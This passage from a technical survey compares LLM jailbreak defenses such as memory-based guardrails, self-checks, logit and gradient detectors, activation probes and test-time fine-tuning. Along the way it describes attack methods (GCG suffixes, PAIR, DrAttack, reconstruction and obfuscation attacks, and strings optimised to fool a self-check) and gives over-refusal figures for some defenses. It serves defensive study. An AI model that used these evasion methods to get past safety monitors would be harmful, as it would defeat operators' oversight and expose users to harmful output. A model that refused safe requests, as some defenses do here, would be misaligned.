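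Starting with an empty memory and learning only from its own mistakes, GuardrailAgent raised its detection rate on prompts from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 jailbreaks. With its memory already built, it detected 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4, but it had a higher false alarm rate, 1.6% compared with 0.1%. Chang and colleagues chose old, weakly protected models as targets to isolate what the defense contributed. ChatGPT-5 generated the harmless prompts, and real traffic would probably contain more difficult ones.

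Consulting this memory takes several LLM calls. Checking the prompt took 6.8 seconds on average and checking the answer took another 3.6 seconds, mostly spent waiting for an outside service. A request that went through both checks cost about $0.009, which would come to roughly $9,000 a day for a service handling a million such requests daily. Like Safety Reasoner, such a system would probably have to run behind a cheaper detector that selects which requests to pass on.

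### Attacks that match nothing in memory

Retrieval works when a new attack resembles an old one. Attacks that insert different requests into a fixed template are easy to catch because most of the text stays the same. After a few examples, GuardrailAgent caught nearly all of these. It did worse against PAIR and a related method called TAP, in which an LLM rewrites each prompt. Even with a full memory, it caught only 70% to 77% of PAIR attacks, depending on the protected model. Each prompt had its own wording, so it differed greatly from the stored ones even though they used the same technique.

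Attacks that use an unfamiliar technique are even harder to handle. If no stored pattern is similar enough, ShieldLearner retrieves none and relies on its general principles. Self-Evolving Defense uses the closest policies it has, even if they concern something else, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well on attacks that differ substantially from earlier failures. The general layer of each memory is meant to help when no stored example matches, and sometimes it does. When Chang and colleagues replaced words in known jailbreaks with synonyms, the comparison with stored prompts missed more of them, but GuardrailAgent's overall detection rate on prompts held up because its summaries of techniques still applied. This was a much easier test than a new technique would be, however, because only the wording had changed.

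None of these studies measures the harder case well. ShieldLearner's difficult test prompts came from the same two public collections of jailbreaks that it learned from. Self-Evolving Defense started each benchmark with an empty memory but then faced the same kind of attack repeatedly, so it had time to learn. The results show that a memory can stop an attack from working repeatedly, but they are much weaker evidence about the first few attempts.

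Like a retraining cycle, a memory can only be updated with failures that the system detects. Chang and colleagues examined jailbreaks that had definitely produced harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B. GuardrailAgent's check on the prompt missed 13.7% of them, and its check on the answer caught 15.9% of those misses. So out of 100 successful jailbreaks, about 14 got past the first check, and only about two of those became new entries in the memory. The other 12 reached the user and added nothing to the memory. Self-Evolving Defense also depends on its judge to detect failures, and that judge is the same LLM that has just given the harmful answer.

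## Asking the protected model to check itself

Self-Evolving Defense, the memory-based system for agents, asks an LLM to judge whether it has just done something harmful. This can work even after a jailbreak has fooled the LLM, because a model that gives a harmful answer can often recognise the harm when asked about it separately. Several defenses rely mainly on this ability and need no memory or labelled attacks.

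### How a fooled model can still recognise harm

The model may check only its own response, without the prompt that contains the jailbreak's disguise. A successful attack still has to produce something usable, so if a user hides a request for bomb-making instructions in a role-play story, the model can check the instructions without the story.

Many jailbreaks exploit a conflict between following instructions and being safe. Asking the model to label a text as harmful or harmless mostly removes this conflict, because a correct label both follows the instruction and is safe.

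Finally, the check can run in a fresh instance of the model, outside the original conversation. If an attacker has made the model begin its answer with "Absolutely! Here's", the fresh instance does not have to continue from those words.

A study of models' internal activations supports this explanation. Chat systems add a few fixed tokens after each user's instruction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the instruction form clusters based on whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the added tokens cluster by whether the model refuses. Removing the added tokens cut Llama-3-Instruct-8B's refusals of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%. A jailbreak could therefore suppress the refusal and leave the model's recognition of harm largely intact.

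Using a fresh instance seems to matter even for much newer models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate code and agents' actions. The models rated their own work more leniently in the conversation where they had produced it than in a new one. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that had followed a prompt injection.

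In a test on code patches, Khullar and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its patch in a later turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. Telling a model that it had written the work made little difference, and more reasoning did not reliably help.

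These experiments did not include answers to jailbreaks, but they are a reason for caution about defenses such as *Think Twice, Generate Once*, which question the model while it is still writing. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when a model rated work by another model or a person, so an operator who tests a self-check on a fixed collection of harmful answers could overestimate how well it works in use.

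### Checking the finished answer

Phute and colleagues' LLM Self Defense, from 2023, is about as simple as a self-check can be:

1. The protected model answers the user's prompt.
2. The system inserts the answer into a template that asks whether the text contains harmful content.
3. Another instance of the model reads the template, without the user's prompt, and replies "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful".
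4. The system withholds the answer if the reply is yes.

Phute and colleagues tested it on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. To get harmful answers from Llama 2, they had it continue a sentence that promised step-by-step instructions. For GPT-3.5, they presented the request as hypothetical, fictional or well-intentioned. Each model then checked its own answers and the other model's, with the question placed either before or after the text.

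| Model doing the check | Model that wrote the answers | Harmful caught, question before / after | Harmless flagged, question before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 98% | 42% / 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 38% |

Putting the question after the text instead of before it hardly changed the share of harmful answers caught, but it greatly reduced Llama 2's false alarms. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues think the question primed the model to look for harm, though they did not test this directly. Their explanation is consistent with how these models process text from left to right, since a question at the end cannot change how the model has already represented the words before it.

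They say the method reduces attack success to "virtually 0", but the sample is small. Catching 98% of 50 answers means missing one, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 11%. The task was also fairly easy, because they had picked explicitly harmful Llama 2 answers. They tried to include GCG attacks but could not get the program to work.

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested self-checking against GCG attacks in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, comparing checks that read the prompt, the answer, or both. Without a defense, prompts with GCG suffixes succeeded 95% of the time against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 45% of the time against Llama 2. When each model checked its own answers, the rates fell to 0% and 1%. When OpenAI's moderation service checked Vicuna's answers instead, 86% of attacks still succeeded.

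Llama Guard 2, a detector that Meta fine-tuned from Llama 3, also did worse on these attacks than Llama 3 did when simply asked about harm. Brown and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the detector more likely to misjudge text that looks unnatural.

They conclude that adversarial suffixes make a model write harmful text without impairing its ability to recognise that text as harmful. The evidence for this is better when the model checks the answer than when it checks the prompt. Given harmless prompts with a GCG suffix attached, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged all of them, and GPT-4 flagged 68%. None of these models flagged more than 2% of the same kind of prompt without a suffix. A model checking the prompt may therefore have been reacting partly to the strange suffix, which it normally doesn't see when it checks only the answer.

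### Fooling the same model twice

An adaptive attacker has to get past the model when it answers and again when it checks. Brown and colleagues first optimised a single suffix to do both. With Vicuna in both roles and a check that read only the prompt, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 95% against Vicuna alone. The rate was lower because a suffix that has to serve two purposes is worse at each.

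A check that reads only the answer is harder to manipulate, since the attacker doesn't write the answer. Brown and colleagues got around this by telling the protected model to copy a second string to the end of its answer, which they had optimised to make the check reply that the text was harmless. Vicuna gave harmful answers in 67% of attempts, and its own check stopped none of them. When the check read the prompt as well as the answer, 21% of attacks succeeded. Brown and colleagues say these are not the strongest possible attacks on their defense.

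### Checking the prompt while the model answers

Checking an answer after it is finished makes the user wait for two models, one after the other. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead runs the check in parallel. The system has one instance of an LLM answer the prompt normally while it asks a second instance of the same LLM whether the prompt is harmful. It holds back the answer until the check is done. If the second instance replies "No", the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the reply identifies the harmful part of the prompt, and the system sends a refusal that mentions it.

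Wang and colleagues wrote two versions of the question. In the direct version, they ask the model which part of the prompt might violate its safety policies or be an attempt at a jailbreak. In the intent version, they ask it to summarise in one sentence what the user really wants, then judge the summary. The intent version also includes two worked examples, one harmful and one harmless.

They tested both versions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against ten kinds of attack and on 805 ordinary prompts. The attack success rates in the table are simple averages over the ten attacks.

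| Protected model | Check | Attack success rate | Ordinary prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 65.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Direct question | 59.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Intent question | 23.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4 | None | 31.5% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4 | Direct question | 5.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4 | Intent question | 9.4% | 97.0% |

Asking GPT-3.5 to state the intent first made the check far more useful, but GPT-4 did better with the direct question. Wang and colleagues think this is because the direct question relies more on the model's own ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, while the intent question guides the reasoning of a less capable model.

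One of the attacks, DrAttack, splits a harmful request into fragments that look harmless. GPT-3.5 missed every DrAttack prompt when asked the direct question and missed 86% of them when asked about intent. Some attacks also got past both instances. Of 100 PAIR prompts, 11 passed GPT-4's direct check, and GPT-4 answered 10 of those 11, although it answered only 33 of the 100 without the check.

The absolute attack success rates are probably too high. For nine of the ten attacks, Wang and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it contained nothing useful. The false alarm rates are probably too low, because ordinary questions are much easier to recognise as harmless than questions about, say, computer security. Even so, the share of ordinary prompts that GPT-4 answered fell by 2.7 percentage points with the direct check. On a service with 999,000 harmless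 prompts a day, this would mean about 27,000 more refusals a day. The intent question lowered the share by 0.3 points, which would mean about 3,000 more, though that difference comes to only two or three prompts in the test.

The parallel design kept delays short. About 80% of ordinary prompts took no extra time with GPT-3.5 and the intent question, and more than 95% took no extra time in the other three combinations. Jailbreak prompts had longer delays with GPT-4, averaging up to 1.56 seconds for one type of attack, probably because GPT-4's short refusals were ready before the check finished. These delays are differences in total response time. On a service that normally displays an answer as the model writes it, the user would still have to wait for the check before seeing the first word. The operator also pays to process every prompt twice.

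### When a self-check turns into a detector

Running GPT-4 twice is expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained cheaper substitutes. They had GPT-4 answer both questions about each of 38,961 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, then fine-tuned one Llama-2-7b model per question on most of the answers. They used these models to protect GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three open models.

This version of SelfDefend is a separate detector, so the name no longer fits. It was trained to imitate GPT-4's judgement as it was at the time, and replacing the protected model with a better one does not change the detector. As with any other detector, the operator has to collect examples of a new jailbreak technique and retrain it to recognize that technique.

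The fine-tuned models were good detectors for their time. On average across the attacks and protected models, they missed 22.0% of jailbreaks when asked the direct question and 18.4% when asked the intent question, while Llama Guard 3 missed 26.3%. Their average delay was under 0.1 seconds.

However, the smaller model did not learn everything GPT-4 could do. When asked the direct question, GPT-4 missed 14.2% of harmful prompts in Bengali. The model trained on GPT-4's answers to that question missed 71% to 75% of them, because all its training prompts were in English. An operator who replaces GPT-4 with a smaller model to save money therefore has to find out which abilities the smaller model lacks.

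The substitute was much harder to attack than an untrained check. Wang and colleagues used GCG to search for text to make LLM Self Defense reply "no, this is not harmful", and succeeded in 99% of attempts. RLbreaker, a program that learns to rewrite prompts, succeeded in 82%. Against the two fine-tuned models, GCG succeeded in 8% and 9% of attempts and RLbreaker in none. Wang and colleagues were testing their own defense, so an independent attacker might do better, but the gap is very large.

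They recommend using a dedicated model in practice. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) defines "self-examination" as a check by either the same model or a separate safety-focused LLM. It also uses a separate judge, DeepSeek-R1, chosen for its resistance to prompt injection. A defense described as self-checking may therefore depend on a second model that the operator has to maintain.

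### Over-refusal

A defense can also use the model's judgement to improve an answer. Panda, Nizar and Wick (2024), in *LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense*, call this self-improvement when the original model does it and external improvement when another LLM does. Neither requires training. In their experiments on Llama 2 models, self-improvement cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 46% to 0%.

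Panda and colleagues counted refusals of harmless prompts as well as successful attacks, because a system that refuses everything would also score 0% on attack success. Some of the existing defenses they tested refused up to 100% of harmless prompts on standard over-refusal tests. They report that self-improvement kept over-refusal and the loss of general ability small.

Many earlier studies could not have revealed this problem. Varshney, Dolin and colleagues point out in *The Art of Defending* that evaluations had largely overlooked how defenses treat safe inputs. Phute and colleagues did measure false alarms, but they used 50 harmless answers from each model, whereas Panda and colleagues used benchmarks made to measure false alarms.

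Kim and Cho's *Break the Breakout* proposes a related method called self-refine, in which a model revises its answer over several rounds. The paper presents it as a quick way to respond to new attacks, because safety training takes too long, and reports that it works well on models without safety training. Yi and colleagues, by contrast, warn that self-correction may fail when the protected model has had poor safety training. One possible explanation for Kim and Cho's result is that a model can learn during pretraining what harmful text looks like, even if nobody has trained it to refuse.

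### More recent tests

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. Newer studies often compare against the same methods. *DoubtProbe* (2026), for example, includes both of SelfDefend's questions among its baselines on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) tested two prompt-based defenses, self-evaluation and a self-reminder, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. A self-reminder is an instruction to behave safely that the system adds to the conversation before the model answers. Like self-evaluation, it relies on the model's own judgement, but it is not a separate check. The false alarm figures come from XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that can look unsafe.

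| Defense | Average attack success rate over nine attacks | Highest rate for one attack | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 17.8% | 44% | 5.2% |
| Self-reminder | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% |

The reminder stopped more attacks than self-evaluation but refused about four times as many safe prompts. The model refused 8.0% of safe prompts with no defense and 5.2% with self-evaluation. Self-evaluation probably didn't cause this drop, since it can only block answers, not prevent refusals. It had the longest delay of the defenses tested. Over-refusal also remains a problem for separate detectors. Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta, blocked every safe prompt in this test.

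Self-evaluation also worked much better against some attacks than others. It stopped three of the nine completely, while two others succeeded in 38% and 44% of attempts. The near-zero attack success rates that Brown and colleagues found for GCG therefore don't extend to every kind of jailbreak.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried a self-reminder on the same Llama model and on Mistral-7B. It cut attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama and from 50% to 10% on Mistral. They also had each model paraphrase the prompt before answering it, to remove any disguise. This produced the same drop on Llama but raised the rate from 50% to 60% on Mistral.

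This is weak evidence, because each figure comes from only 20 prompts and the increase on Mistral amounts to two extra successes. Niloy and Rahaman's automatic judge also missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which were especially common in Llama's answers, so some of the apparent successes were refusals. The results still support their advice to test a defense on the model it will protect.

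*BELLS-O* covers newer models, including GPT-5.4, but only as outside detectors. Khullar and colleagues had models judge their own work, but not their answers to jailbreaks. So it is still uncertain how well the newest models catch their own answers to jailbreaks.

### What an operator can update

The question put to the model is the easiest part of a self-check to update. An operator can add a newly discovered kind of harm to the question, ask the model to state the user's intent first, or tell the model to decode any encoded text before judging. The operator can also change what the check reads, for example by adding the prompt to a check that had read only the answer. None of these changes requires training, so an edit can take effect on the next request.

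The question can also include examples. Phute and colleagues suggested adding concrete examples of harm, and Panda and colleagues tried improvement with and without examples in the prompt. When a new technique appears, the operator can add one attack that uses it and one harmless look-alike. Each added example makes every check longer and more expensive, so this works for a handful of techniques but not for hundreds.

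The model can write some of this text itself. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) includes a baseline in which the model reviews its earlier answers, summarises attack patterns or safety rules, and adds the summaries to later prompts. Once the summaries grow too long to include in every prompt, the system needs to retrieve the relevant ones, as the memory-based defenses do.

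A yes-or-no answer has no threshold to adjust. The operator can create one by asking for a risk score from 0 to 10, as Khullar and colleagues did for some of their tests, and blocking everything above a chosen score. If the operator can see the probability the model assigns to "Yes", that can serve as the score. Because models may rate their own writing more leniently than other text, the operator should set the threshold using answers the protected model wrote, in the same format as the live system.

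These edits are quick to make, but they still need testing. Just moving the question changed Llama 2's false alarm rate more than fourfold. An edit meant for one new attack can also change the verdict on any other request, so the operator needs to test it on a collection of older attacks and harmless prompts, as with a retrained detector. The wording may also need changing when a new model replaces the old one, since SelfDefend's intent question helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4.

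A new question cannot give the model an ability it lacks. If attackers start requesting answers in a language that the model translates badly, telling the model to translate before checking won't help much. The operator also cannot fix the underlying weakness that let Brown and colleagues' copied string fool Vicuna by rewording the question. New wording might defeat that string, but an attacker could search for another one that works with it.

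In such cases, the operator has to change the model or add a separate detector. *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks* changes the model by merging an external critic model into it and fine-tuning the result on synthetic data, which significantly reduced attack success. But the merged model also answers ordinary users, so an update to the check can alter every answer the service gives.

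## Reading the protected model's internal signals

Brown and colleagues' copied string changed a verdict that the self-check gave as text. Other self-checks instead read the protected model's internal signals. The model computes many of these signals anyway, so reading them can take almost no extra computation. But the signals aren't labeled, so the operator has to work out which values indicate a jailbreak, usually by fitting a small classifier to examples.

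### The first word of the answer

A model that answers a harmful prompt may have come close to refusing it. If it refuses a prompt in 30 of 100 attempts, a single answer will probably not reveal this, but the refusal rate will. Hu and colleagues first estimated the rate directly, by generating 100 answers to each prompt x:

PoR(x) = number of refusals among the 100 answers ÷ 100

This takes far too much computation for a live service, so they instead used the probabilities for the first token of the answer, since refusals tend to begin with a few tokens such as "Sorry", "Cannot" or "I". *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports that "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as Llama 3 8B Instruct's first token on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with a probability of only 0.26.

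Hu and colleagues' method, MULI, uses the whole vocabulary. It converts each token's probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), rescales the results, and computes a weighted sum:

score(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x) + b

Here fᵢ(x) is the rescaled value for token i. The weights wᵢ, the constant b, and the averages and spreads used for rescaling are all fitted. Fitting minimises the errors on labelled prompts plus a penalty proportional to Σ|wᵢ|, which keeps most weights close to zero.

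For the main test, MULI was fitted to Llama 2 7B with 5,082 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests. Of these, 384 were toxic, including 113 jailbreaks. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, MULI caught 42.5% of the toxic test prompts, while Llama Guard caught 5.3% and OpenAI's moderation service 6.1%. Only a quarter of the toxic test prompts were jailbreaks, so these figures mostly measure how well MULI finds toxic prompts that aren't jailbreaks.

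Refitting takes little data. MULI still caught 13.8% of toxic prompts at the same false alarm rate when fitted to ten labelled prompts, only one of them toxic. However, weights fitted to one kind of traffic did worse on another. MULI caught 66.9% of the toxic prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a different log of chatbot conversations, when Hu and colleagues fitted it to that log, and 31.3% when they fitted it to ToxicChat.

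The signal also depends on the model's safety training. Hu and colleagues fitted MULI separately to 15 models. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, it caught 43.9% of toxic prompts with Llama 2 7B, 28.7% with the newer Llama 3 8B, and 18.2% with a compressed version of Llama 2 7B. It generally did better on models that were more resistant to jailbreaks, and the researchers expect it to work poorly on a model with weak safety training.

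Some of the prompts MULI missed were long with a little harmful content, and others were inconspicuous jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues did not test MULI against attackers who target it. An obvious first attempt would be a prompt that dictates the opening words of the answer, as in the "Absolutely! Here's" attack, because it acts directly on the probabilities that MULI reads.

### Gradients

A gradient is a list of numbers describing how a small change to each of a model's parameters would change its loss, the penalty for predicting a given text badly. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) pair each prompt with the answer "Sure" and compute the gradient, which indicates how the parameters would have to change for the model to agree more readily. They found that in certain parts of the model, these changes are similar across harmful prompts and differ from those for harmless prompts.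 The similarity may arise because the changes for harmful prompts all have to undo the same tendency to refuse.

GradSafe is set up once and then scores each new prompt:

1. Take two harmful and two harmless reference prompts, pair each with "Sure", and compute the gradients.
2. Cut the gradients into rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for Llama 2 7B.
3. Average the two harmful gradients in each slice to get a reference.
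4. Keep the slices where the harmful prompts are much closer to the reference than the harmless ones. With the published cutoff, about 200,000 remain.
5. For a new prompt x, compute the average similarity to the reference over the remaining slices P, and flag the prompt if the score exceeds 0.25:

score(x) = (1 ÷ |P|) × Σ cos(gₚ(x), gₚʳᵉᶠ)

Here gₚ(x) is the new prompt's gradient in slice p and gₚʳᵉᶠ is the reference. On ToxicChat, GradSafe reached an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.52 for Llama Guard and 0.37 for Llama 2 when Xie and colleagues asked it whether each prompt was safe. GradSafe used the same Llama 2 model, so the model's gradients separated safe from unsafe prompts much better than its answers did. The false alarm rate was still high. On XSTest, GradSafe caught 190 of 200 unsafe prompts and flagged about 32 of 250 safe ones, as calculated from the published precision and recall.

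Four reference prompts are easy to replace when attacks change. If the operator has more labelled examples, a variant called GradSafe-Adapt trains a logistic regression on the similarities to give more weight to the more informative slices.

GradSafe's settings may not suit another model. In *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) ran GradSafe with its original settings on five models. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 97% of GCG attacks and 99% of DrAttack prompts. On Llama 3 8B it caught none of either, and on Vicuna-7B it caught at most 3% of any attack. Leng and colleagues were promoting a rival defense, and a threshold chosen for Llama 2 may have been wrong for the other models. An operator who replaced the protected model without adjusting GradSafe would make the same mistake.

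Gradients can also help an attacker. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* added GradSafe's score to the quantity that an attack program minimises, so the program searched for prompts that would both work and have gradients unlike the reference. This made GradSafe ineffective. The attack needs the model's gradients, so it mainly threatens open models.

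### Constitutional Classifiers++

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's successor to its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers, combines a probe with a separate detector. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by attacking the older design, whose output classifier does not see the prompt.

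Two kinds of attack got through. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents food flavourings. Some disguised answers make sense only alongside the prompt.

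These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Since the drop varies so much between attacks, attackers can probably find disguises that do less damage.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It evaluates the prompt first, then re-evaluates the exchange as the model writes. The safeguards then used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to process every answer.

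Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using two stages. A small classifier screened every exchange and sent the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The first stage could tolerate many false alarms because each one led only to a second check.

In the final system, a probe replaces the small classifier. For each token t, it computes a score

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

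where ψₜ is the activations of all the layers joined into one long list, and W and b are learned. A standard function turns the score into a probability of harm. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry lesson and only one goes on to a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the lesson. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ, and weight the penalty at each position by

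wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ₛ ÷ τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange and τ is 1. A position with a score of 4 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can therefore treat the lesson as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange brings a heavy penalty. The averaging stops a single odd token from triggering a flag.

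The training data come from the same kind of written rules as in 2025, and the probe needed only about a quarter of them. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the data, although labels taken directly from the data generator worked about as well.

With the probe, the attack success rate was about 1.4% on roughly 7,000 jailbreak exchanges written by people whose work was not in the training data. The probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 when both were set to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

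In the production version, the probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of them. For those, the system also runs the Haiku classifier and decides using 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

| System | Compute cost, older design = 100% | Production traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
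| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A high-risk jailbreak is one that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The 0.050% refusal rate, or one in 2,000 queries, comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system processes real traffic without acting on its decisions. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% of queries when they rebuilt it, so much of the improvement came from something other than the probe.

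The redesign saves a great deal of compute, but the evidence that it improves robustness is weaker. At the older design's rate, testers would expect about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that the redesign helped. However, Anthropic also changed the protected model, half of the target questions and the rewards during these tests.

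No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Bounty participants had found none for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that regular human red-teaming is still essential, because a system tuned only on synthetic tests can overfit to them.

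### A growing store of activations

Leng and colleagues' own defense keeps a store of activations from past jailbreaks and harmless prompts, which they liken to the memory of an immune system. It resembles GuardrailAgent's memory, except that it compares the protected model's activations instead of the texts' embeddings:

1. The system finds the layer where stored attacks and stored harmless prompts differ most, meaning that their average cosine similarity is lowest.
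2. It takes the new prompt's activations h(x) at that layer, for the prompt's last token, and retrieves the most similar entries of each kind.
3. It averages the retrieved attacks into hᵃ and the retrieved harmless prompts into hᵇ. If cos(hᵃ, h(x)) is greater than cos(hᵇ, h(x)), it labels the prompt a jailbreak.
4. GPT-4o-mini drafts a response in light of this label, and a second instance of GPT-4o-mini reviews the draft. They repeat this until the reviewer is satisfied.
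5. The system adds the prompt's activations to the store under the final label, if the attack is new or the example is good enough.

Learning a new attack therefore requires only a new entry, but an outside model labels it. The table shows the share of attacks caught on Llama 2 7B, with averages calculated from the published rates.

| Attack | Store only | GPT-4o-mini only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
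| GCG | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| PAIR | 72% | 57% | 76% |
| DrAttack | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Base64 | 0% | 88% | 60% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3% | 16% | 19% |
| Average | 50% | 71% | 70% |

The full system did no better on average than GPT-4o-mini alone, although Leng and colleagues call both parts indispensable. The store helped against PAIR but hurt against DrAttack and Base64. The store missed every Base64 attack, and its wrong labels probably misled the reviewer. If the reviewer accepts a wrong label, the system may save an attack as a harmless prompt and become worse at catching the next one.

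In a separate experiment, detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when the store could grow and stayed flat when it could not. As with the text memories, this is evidence about repeated attacks. Leng and colleagues estimate that the system also adds about 10 seconds to each request.

### Turning detected attacks into training data

A detected attack can also be used to change the protected model. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attaches a detector to a model and fine-tunes the model whenever the detector finds a successful jailbreak.

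The detector has two trained parts. One is a "gist token", an artificial token that the system places after the answer so that the model's activations there summarise whether the answer was harmful. The other is a small classifier that reads those activations. Yu and colleagues trained both on harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals, without any disguised prompts. After each detection, the system takes three steps:

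1. It saves the jailbreak prompt together with a refusal.
2. It fine-tunes a small set of added weights in the model's last 15 layers on the saved pairs, mixed with ordinary questions and answers to limit over-refusal.
3. It trains the detector further on the jailbreak's harmful answer and on the refusal.

The detector reads a layer that comes before the added weights, so fine-tuning does not change the activations it reads. A simpler version, which had no gist token and whose detector read the final layer, ended up refusing 19.7% of harmless requests on Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.2% for the full version. Fine-tuning had changed the activations that the simpler detector relied on. Yu and colleagues report that such a detector mistakes more harmless requests for jailbreaks, and that these requests then become training data.

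The main text-based test used I-FSJ, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers. On Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 2.6% over the whole test and to zero in its second half. On Llama 3 8B, it fell from 94.3% to 1.0%.

On Llama 3, the detector caught a surprisingly low 40% of the jailbreaks, and just 18.2% without further training. Yu and colleagues suspect length was the cause. The detector's training prompts averaged 13 tokens and the answers 271, whereas the attack prompts averaged 3,061. A detector that reads activations can apparently lose most of its accuracy when inputs are much longer, even if the protected model stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues cut off their test exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so their probe's 1.4% may not hold for longer conversations.

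Test-Time Immunization worked despite its weak detector because the test repeated the same attack, and after each detection the method trained the model to refuse later attempts. Half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, far more than an ordinary service receives. The published procedure also returns the harmful answer that triggered the update, so the first few attacks succeed unless the operator blocks flagged answers.

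Training a model against one attack did not always protect it from others. Yu and colleagues trained an image-reading model to resist Figstep, which writes the harmful request inside a picture, and then froze the model. Attacks from MM-SafetyBench, which use more elaborate pictures, still succeeded 84.3% of the time, down from 99.8%. Training on the MM-SafetyBench attacks instead stopped Figstep completely.

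Detection added only 0.4% to the running time. But this design lets live traffic change the model that everyone uses. A false alarm trains the model to refuse a harmless request, and an attacker might try to cause false alarms. Yu and colleagues did not test this. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters.

### A safety token after the answer

*STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes the check part of the model's normal output. After finishing its answer, the protected model writes one more token, either "safe" or "harm", and the system replaces the answer with a refusal if the token is "harm". SelfDefend, which shares several authors with STShield, runs the check in a separate instance.

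The model is trained on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 100 harmful ones. On the ordinary instructions, it learns to answer as before and write "safe". On the harmful ones, the training program simulates jailbreaks by making small changes to the embeddings, the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. This is faster than searching for words that fool the model. The program chooses changes that push the model to comply and then write "safe". With those changes in place, it trains the model to write "harm" if it complies and "safe" if it refuses.

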